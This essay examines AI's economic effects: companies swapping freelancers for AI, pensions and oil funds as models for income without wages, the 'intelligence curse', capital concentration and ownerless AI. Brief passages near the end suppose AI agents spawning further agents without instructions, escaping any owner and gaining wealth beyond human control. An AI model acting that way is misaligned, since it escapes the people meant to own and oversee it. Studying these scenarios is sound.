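Freelancers are among the easiest workers for companies to replace, since companies hire them by the task and can stop at any time. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) studies this in individual companies. Stevens works at Ramp, which can see what its business customers buy because it provides their corporate cards and pays their bills.

The data cover the third quarter of 2021 through the third quarter of 2025, for companies that were using online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, in the first half of 2022. The marketplaces' share of these companies' spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the companies that had hired freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 hired none three years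 later.

These trends alone don't show that AI replaced the freelancers, because companies might have cut back for other reasons. So Stevens compares companies that had relied heavily on freelancers with companies that had used them little, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The heavy users cut their freelance spending more and increased their AI spending more, as we would expect if AI was replacing freelancers. For each dollar they cut from freelance work, relative to the light users, their AI spending rose by about three cents.

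For companies with a moderate reliance on freelancers, the figure was 30 cents, and Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between that and three cents. Even the three cents is uncertain, because the most exposed companies cut freelancers' share of their spending by 15 percentage points and raised AI's share by 0.8 points, which works out at about five cents. The paper is also unclear about who these companies are. It describes them both as the top quarter of the sample and as companies that spent at least 75 percent of their money on freelancers, which would be a very unusual group when the overall share was below 1 percent.

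The real cost of replacing a freelancer may also be higher. The data leave out AI from Google, Microsoft and Meta, and the wages of engineers who set the systems up. The comparison also subtracts the least exposed companies' AI spending, although some of the spending common to both groups may have paid for work that freelancers used to do. And a company that stopped using Upwork might have hired the same designer directly. A fair reading is that the cost is a few cents plus some costs that the data omit, which would still be a very large saving.

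### Where the other 97 cents can go

A company that saves the 97 cents can pay more to its owners, charge its customers less, pay its remaining staff more, or invest. Taxes will usually take part of it. Stevens has no data on which of these happened, so any estimate of the effect on demand has to rest on assumptions.

The table gives a rough estimate using Imas's numbers. It assumes that workers and customers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar, that owners spend 20 cents, and that the freelancer finds no other work. It leaves out the three cents that go to the AI company and values purchases at the original prices.

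| Use of the 97 cents | Change in consumption | Change in investment |
|---|---|---|
| Owners receive it and leave what they don't spend in the bank | −$0.71 | $0 |
| Customers receive it through lower prices | −$0.03 | $0 |
| The company spends it on data centers | −$0.90 | +$0.97 |

The freelancer loses a dollar of income in all three rows, but total demand falls sharply only in the first, and even there a bank may lend the money to someone who will invest it. In the second row, consumption hardly changes, though a different person does the consuming.

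Rising share prices can temporarily reduce the drop in spending in the first row. If investors expect the extra 97 cents of profit every year and value the company at 40 times its earnings, its shares gain about $39 in value. If shareholders spend two cents for each extra dollar of stock wealth, they spend about 78 cents more a year, which nearly replaces the freelancer's lost 90 cents. At 30 times earnings, they spend 58 cents more. This crude calculation shows how consumption could stay strong while income moves from wages to profits, as it has in 2026. That strength is fragile because a fall in share prices would remove the extra spending without giving the freelancer any work back.

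### What AI agents buy

AI agents can now place orders, which raises the possibility of customers who aren't people. If an agent orders $80 worth of groceries for a family, the purchase is still ordinary human consumption, because the family wants the food, pays for it and eats it. If an agent working for a software company rents $80 worth of computing to finish a program, the purchase keeps a machine running. Only this second kind of purchase would remain in a machine-only economy.

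Official accounts record a family's groceries as household consumption and a software company's computing as a business cost, whether a person or an AI agent placed the order. They therefore don't show how much agents buy.

Adding up agents' payments would also be misleading. Suppose a data center buys $10 worth of electricity and sells $30 worth of computing to an AI company, which sells a $50 service to a bank. If agents handled all three sales, their purchases would total $90, but the bank would receive only $50 worth of services. Splitting the work among more companies would raise the total without increasing output.

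The closest thing to a measurement is what businesses pay for AI to do work. In the Ramp data, this rose from zero to 2.85 percent of spending in under four years, reaching about 20 times what the same companies spent on freelance marketplaces. Ramp's customers are not typical, and the companies in this sample were already outsourcing work. The payments go from companies to AI providers, so they don't show AI buying anything for itself. The money belongs to the companies, whose owners can stop paying whenever the work is no longer worth the price.

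## Comparing societies: people who live on income other than wages

Retirees live largely on pensions. Alaskans receive a yearly payment from a state investment fund, and citizens of Norway and Saudi Arabia benefit from their countries' oil exports. In each case someone has wanted to pay less, and the outcome shows how secure the income was.

### Pensioners who vote

During the Depression of the 1930s, when factories stood idle, a California doctor named Francis Townsend proposed paying $200 a month to every retired American over 60, on condition that they spend it within 30 days. The spending was supposed to revive the economy, and more than a million people joined clubs that supported the plan. Few proposals have come closer to paying people to consume. In 1935 Congress instead created Social Security, which bases pensions on past wages.

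Retired workers now receive about $2,070 a month from Social Security on average. They and their employers paid taxes toward these benefits, but the US Supreme Court held in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that workers have no accrued property right to them and that Congress can change them. The court ruled against Ephram Nestor, who had paid in for 19 years and lost his pension when the government deported him for having once been a Communist.

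Congress has rarely dared to cut Social Security benefits. In 2005 President George W. Bush proposed moving part of younger workers' payroll taxes into private accounts. His party controlled both houses, but neither voted on the plan. Congress did cut benefits in 1983, when the system was months away from running short of money. It raised the full retirement age from 65 to 67, but so gradually that the whole increase applies only to people born in 1960 or later.

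A firmer legal claim doesn't help much if the payer has no money. Michigan's constitution protects public pensions, but after Detroit filed for bankruptcy in 2013, a federal judge ruled that the city could cut its pensions. Most retired civilian employees lost 4.5 percent of their pensions and all future cost-of-living increases.

Workers pay most of the cost of pensions, and they have a personal reason to support them because most have aging parents and expect to grow old themselves. The owners of a fully automated economy would have less reason to imagine themselves without property and dependent on similar payments. But people without wages would make up nearly the whole electorate in that economy, whereas retirees today are a minority.

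### The dividend in Alaska

Since 1976 Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into the Permanent Fund. According to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), the fund has grown to $91.9 billion and supplies about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue. The fund holds roughly $150,000 for each person who receives its dividend.

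Alaska cannot spend the principal of its Permanent Fund without amending the state constitution, but the dividend has much weaker protection. A formula in state law takes 21 percent of the fund's net income over five years, sets aside half of that, and divides it equally among eligible residents. In 2016 the formula produced about $1.36 billion. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half, so each resident received $1,022 instead of around $2,000. A state senator and two former legislators sued and lost. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court held that the fund's income has to go through the ordinary budget, where the legislature must approve the dividend every year and the governor can veto it.

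The formula is still in the law, but as of 2025 lawmakers had not used it for a decade (Alaska Public Media, *2025 PFD applications are open now through March 31*, 2025). Between 2018 and 2024 the payment ranged from $992 to $3,284, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. For 2025 the governor proposed about $3,900 and the legislature approved $1,000, which KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) calls the smallest in the state's history after inflation. The 2026 payment was $1,000, plus $200 to help with energy costs (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). At $1,000, the basic dividend takes about a sixth of what the fund sends the state each year.

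Alaskan businesses advertise sales when the dividend arrives each October, but their interest in these customers hasn't stopped the legislature from spending most of the fund's income on other things. Alaskans also want schools and roads, and the state has had no personal income tax since 1980, so cutting the dividend is often the easiest way to pay for them. Schools were competing for oil revenue even after a war raised prices. Smith (2026) reports in *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus* that they will receive $115 million of this year's windfall of nearly $600 million.

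Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, objects that cutting the dividend hurts middle- and lower-income families most. The arithmetic supports this, since a $1,000 cut takes 5 percent of a $20,000 income but only half a percent of a $200,000 income. Voting has preserved the dividend for more than 40 years, but not at the level set by law.

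### Norway's fund without a dividend

Norway also saves its oil money in a fund. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on what AI could do to governments' incentives, estimates that the fund was worth over $1.7 trillion by early 2025, or more than $300,000 per person. Norwegians don't receive checks from the fund and can't sell shares of it. The government spends some of the money, along with tax revenue, on pensions, hospitals and other services.

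A guideline adopted in 2001 limits this spending, on average over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation. In 2017 the government lowered its estimate of that return from 4 to 3 percent. At 3 percent, a fund of $300,000 per person supplies about $9,000 per person a year. Spending from the fund kept rising despite the lower estimate, because the fund had grown so much.

A parliamentary majority could drop the guideline, so Norwegians rely on their vote over the money and a long habit of restraint. Drago and Laine quote the economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest, capable bureaucracy when it found oil. Norway also still depends on its people's work. Oil supplies only about 30 percent of state revenue by Drago and Laine's figures, and most working-age Norwegians have jobs and pay tax on their wages.

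### Citizens and migrants in Saudi Arabia

Oil has supplied about 75 percent of the Saudi government's revenue, according to Drago and Laine. Citizens receive much of their share as salaries for government jobs, along with subsidies and free health care. In the kingdom's Basic Law, the government promises support in sickness and old age, but Saudis can't vote it out if it breaks that promise.

In September 2016, after oil prices fell, the Saudi government cancelled many bonuses and allowances for its employees. It restored them the following April, amid online calls for protests. In January 2018, after the government introduced a sales tax and raised fuel prices, the king ordered an extra 1,000 riyals (about $267) a month for state employees. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, the government ended that allowance and tripled the sales tax to 15 percent, where it has remained. So even without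 elections, Saudi citizens can sometimes get a cut reversed, but only when the government can afford to give in.

More than 13 million of the 32 million people in Saudi Arabia's 2022 census were foreigners. Most have no claim on the oil money beyond what an employer pays them, and their right to stay generally depends on having a job. In 2017 the government began charging foreign workers a monthly fee for each family member living with them, and raised it every year until 2020. Hundreds of thousands of workers left, and others sent their families home. Shops and landlords lost customers, but the government kept the fee.

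The migrants were useful both as workers and as consumers, while many citizens held government jobs that existed partly to give them an income. Citizenship protected people's purchasing power better than being useful as a worker or a consumer did.

### Whether oil money makes governments less accountable

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource, usually oil, instead of from taxing its people. Many expect such governments to be less accountable, because they don't need taxpayers' cooperation and can buy off or suppress opponents. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences.

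Comparisons between countries can mislead, since Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much more than oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more authoritarian, and if anything made them less so. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. For the years after these takeovers, they again found that oil made a move to democracy less likely.

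There is also evidence against the idea that people care less about government money they didn't pay in tax. In experiments in Ghana and Uganda, Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues (2019) found that people were about as willing to hold leaders to account for oil revenue and foreign aid as for taxes. Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. On balance, oil money since the 1970s has probably helped autocrats stay in power, but it doesn't reliably turn democracies into autocracies.

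Autocrats also differ in how they spend the money. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, quoted by Drago and Laine, compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to rulers' fear of revolt. Oman's sultan was fighting an insurgency when he took power in 1970.

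### If governments no longer need their people

Drago and Laine argue that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money or affect who holds power. Schools, for example, produce workers whom the state can tax. If AI does the work, a government can tax AI companies instead and gains nothing financially from educating anyone. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse and expect it to be worse than the oil curse, because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving.

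Drago and Laine also respond to the claim that consumer demand would preserve people's economic standing. They argue that, as in von Neumann's economy, most businesses that serve ordinary people would fade, while landlords and energy companies would do better than ever by selling to other powerful organizations. They add that a preference for human teachers wouldn't save teachers' jobs if nobody had a reason to fund the schools.

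Pensions are a problem for a strong version of this argument. A government earns little from keeping an 85-year-old alive, yet democracies spend enormous sums doing so. This fits Drago and Laine's second reason, since pensioners vote. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether elections would still influence what governments do. Drago and Laine consider democracy probably necessary for escaping the curse. They doubt the threat of revolt would be enough, because a government with advanced AI could detect opponents early and use autonomous drones against them.

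*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar loss that nobody plans. People now influence the economy by working and by choosing what to buy. As AI replaces their labor, they lose wages and with them much of their spending power, so firms have less reason to serve them. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need.

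A government could prevent the poverty by taxing AI firms and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would give the state more leverage over people just as it came to need them less. Today a government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and carry weapons, and any of them can refuse. If machines replaced people in all these roles, citizens would depend on the state's payments and have little to withhold.

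Oil states are a poor test on this point. The Saudi government needed engineers to run its oil fields, and when it restored allowances in 2017, the money went to its own soldiers and officials, whose loyalty it needed. Even Equatorial Guinea's president needs human guards. None of these rulers has faced a completely unnecessary population, so their record probably understates how far an automated government could neglect its people. But it may overstate the temptation to neglect them, because no oil state has been rich enough to support everyone at a trivial cost.

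*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this process depends on AI being misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals people don't want. AI that faithfully served everyone could help people notice and resist a loss of influence, but AI that faithfully serves its owner does nothing for people who own none. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose control of their institutions. This objection matters for forecasting, since failing institutions could also disrupt the building of data centers, but it matters less if we take full automation as given.

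### Inheritance in a world without wages

People who own machines wouldn't need a government to pay them, but over a few generations ownership might concentrate in fewer hands. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that Piketty was wrong to say wealth naturally concentrated in the past, but that it would do so under full automation.

Until now, returns on capital have tended to fall as people accumulate more of it. Trammell and Patel compare owners of capital to people who own oases in a desert. Each owner gains by digging another well, but if they all do it, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and everyone else benefits. As in the growth models, returns on machines fall this way only while machines need workers. Once they don't, their owners can keep reinvesting without driving returns down nearly as far.

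Differences in saving then grow into very large differences in wealth. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and earn 20 percent a year. One reinvests 90 percent of its income and the other 50 percent, so their fortunes grow by 18 and 10 percent a year. After 50 years the first family is about 33 times as rich as the second, and the second family's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to 3 percent. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to earn higher returns as well, because many of the fastest-growing companies are private and accept only large investors.

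Once labor is unnecessary, inheritance would become far more important, because children who inherit nothing could no longer work their way up. A family or country that spent its fortune couldn't earn it back. Poor countries have often grown quickly by giving their workers better equipment, but doing so would no longer bring any special advantage. Natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, so they would not soon close the gap between poor and rich countries.

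Trammell and Patel therefore favor a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide. Under full automation, governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work. But capital would be harder to tax, because investors could shift it between countries faster. Suppose an investor has $100 in each of two countries and responds to a tax increase in one by putting all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital after about eight years at a 5 percent return, or in less than a year at a 100 percent return.

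*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* objects to jumping straight to an economy where labor earns nothing. For capital to grow without limit, its return must stay high enough forever to cover wear and obsolescence and still reward saving. Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If a chip loses 30 percent of its value each year, it has to earn 35 percent for its owner to make 5 percent. The post also warns that taxing capital too early would hurt workers. Under a 50 percent tax, savers who want a 4 percent return after tax need 8 percent before it, so they would invest less and workers would have fewer tools. This is a good reason not to adopt the tax while wages still depend on investment, but a much weaker one once nobody lives on wages.

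One critic, a co-author of Kulveit's, argues in a comment under the essay that AI systems, not rich families, may end up owning the capital. The comment cites *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which disputes the idea that humanity could live comfortably as a class of investors. The paper argues that rapid change would keep creating new kinds of assets, which AI systems would understand better than human investors could. People could then lose their wealth through ordinary trading, without any theft or change in the law. This argument is less convincing for someone who holds a broad fund and has a trustworthy AI to manage it.

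### How small a share would be enough

Even the less thrifty family in the example becomes 117 times richer. As with wages, a small share of a much larger output could be enough. This is the most serious reason to think ordinary people could stay secure.

Suppose output is 100 and the poorer half of Americans receive 15 of it, mostly as wages. After full automation, their only income comes from their property, which makes up about 2.5 percent of household wealth today. If that entitled them to 2.5 percent of output, they would be as well off as before once output reached 600. But Trammell and Patel note that about half of this group's wealth is real estate, mostly ordinary homes, which are not used to run robots or data centers. If only the other half earned a share of the new output, output would have to reach 1,200. If output doubled every four years, that would take about 14 years, and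 they would need something else to live on in the meantime. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all, and growth would not help them without a transfer.

The transfer could be cheap, though. If output rose a hundredfold, 1 percent of it would give everyone today's average income. Americans already devote about 5 percent of GDP to Social Security. Only unusually selfish owners, or a government that ignored its voters completely, would refuse so little. Owners would still lose money by paying, and competition between countries could make even small taxes hard to collect, but this argument requires only a little goodwill or political pressure. The main economic danger, which Pueyo raised, is that richer buyers could outbid people for scarce essentials.

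In a thought experiment by the economist Garett Jones, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026), AI makes capital so plentiful that it is "unpriced like air", and capital's share of income falls to zero. Owning no machines would then be no hardship, but as in Garicano's case of superabundant compute, income would go to whoever controlled what was still scarce, such as land or energy.

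People also have time to protect themselves before their work loses its value. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* points out that those who might become an underclass still have considerable political power, and that the US government could tax AI companies, take them over or restrict automation. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even after people's work loses its value, because people can have power through their ability to cause destruction as well as through being needed for production. The commenter replies that biological weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a government run by machines, and that a state might want to control a population that could use them. This seems right, so laws and institutions that people establish while they are still needed look like better protection than threats they could make later.

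### Who would hold the claim

Proposals for supporting people after full automation can pay out the same amount at first and still differ in who could stop the payments.

| | Universal share ownership | Public wealth fund | Tax-funded basic income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the assets | Each person | The state | Private owners |
| What a person can claim | Dividends, and the shares themselves | Whatever the law or the budget provides | A payment set by law |
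| Who can end it | A government willing to seize property | A majority that changes the law or the budget | A majority that changes the law or the budget |
| How it can fail without being abolished | People sell their shares, or profits move to other companies | Politicians spend the money or invest it badly | The tax base moves abroad |

Share ownership gives people the strongest legal claim, because governments usually have to compensate people whose property they take, but people can lose that claim by selling their shares. When Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash immediately. A rule against selling would prevent this. For example, in 1971 Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims partly by giving them shares in new corporations, which they generally still can't sell. But the original shares went only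 to people alive at the time, and those born later have had to inherit shares or wait for a corporation to issue more.

An endowment for each new generation would solve that problem. Piketty proposes giving everyone €120,000 at age 25, funded by taxes on wealth and inheritance, according to notes on a talk (Princeton, 2025). People could still spend it all, which would be far more dangerous without wages to fall back on. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how quickly people can spend their assets.

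A public fund avoids these problems because nobody can sell their part of it, and newborns are included automatically. It also lets a government support people from its own investments instead of collecting a new tax from owners every year. The rules for paying out matter as much as the rules for saving. Alaska's constitution, for example, protects the money in the fund but leaves the dividend to the annual budget. An amendment that protected both would give residents a claim close to ownership, though politicians would then have to find money for schools elsewhere.

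A basic income is the quickest to introduce and the easiest to withdraw. Its recipients own nothing that would keep paying them if the law changed, while the machines stay in private hands and their owners have good reason to lobby for lower taxes. It becomes harder to withdraw when everyone receives it, as has happened with pensions, but only because voters defend it.

### When nobody owns the AI

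All three arrangements assume that people, companies or governments own the machines, as they do under current law. AI systems cannot own property or hold bank accounts, and the money they earn belongs to whoever owns or operates them. In 2025 a US appeals court also ruled that a machine can't be the author of a copyrighted work, so something an AI makes entirely alone may have no copyright owner.

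The law assumes that a business's owner can be found. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) considers what happens when the owner can't be. An automated newsletter could keep collecting subscriptions and paying for its servers after every record of its owner had disappeared. Fagan also discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's worry about AI agents that create further agents without instructions. Their makers might deny owning them to avoid tax. If an owned business and an ownerless one each earn $100 in profit, the owned business pays $21 in US federal corporate tax, while the ownerless one may keep everything. Over time the untaxed business can charge less and take the other's customers, much as ownerless firms outgrow the rest in Pueyo's thought experiment.

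Fagan thinks existing property law can deal with this. Under the doctrine of accession, the owner of a thing also owns what it produces, as the owner of a cow owns its calf, so a traceable agent would belong to its creator. For untraceable software on rented servers, Fagan would apply the rule of first possession, which gives unowned things to the first person to take control of them. Governments or charities could offer bounties when capturing the software costs more than it is worth.

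These rules would keep AI under human ownership, but they wouldn't spread that ownership widely. A company with excellent AI of its own would probably be the first to capture a valuable piece of stray software. A government could instead claim such software for a public fund, much as American states already take custody of forgotten bank accounts.
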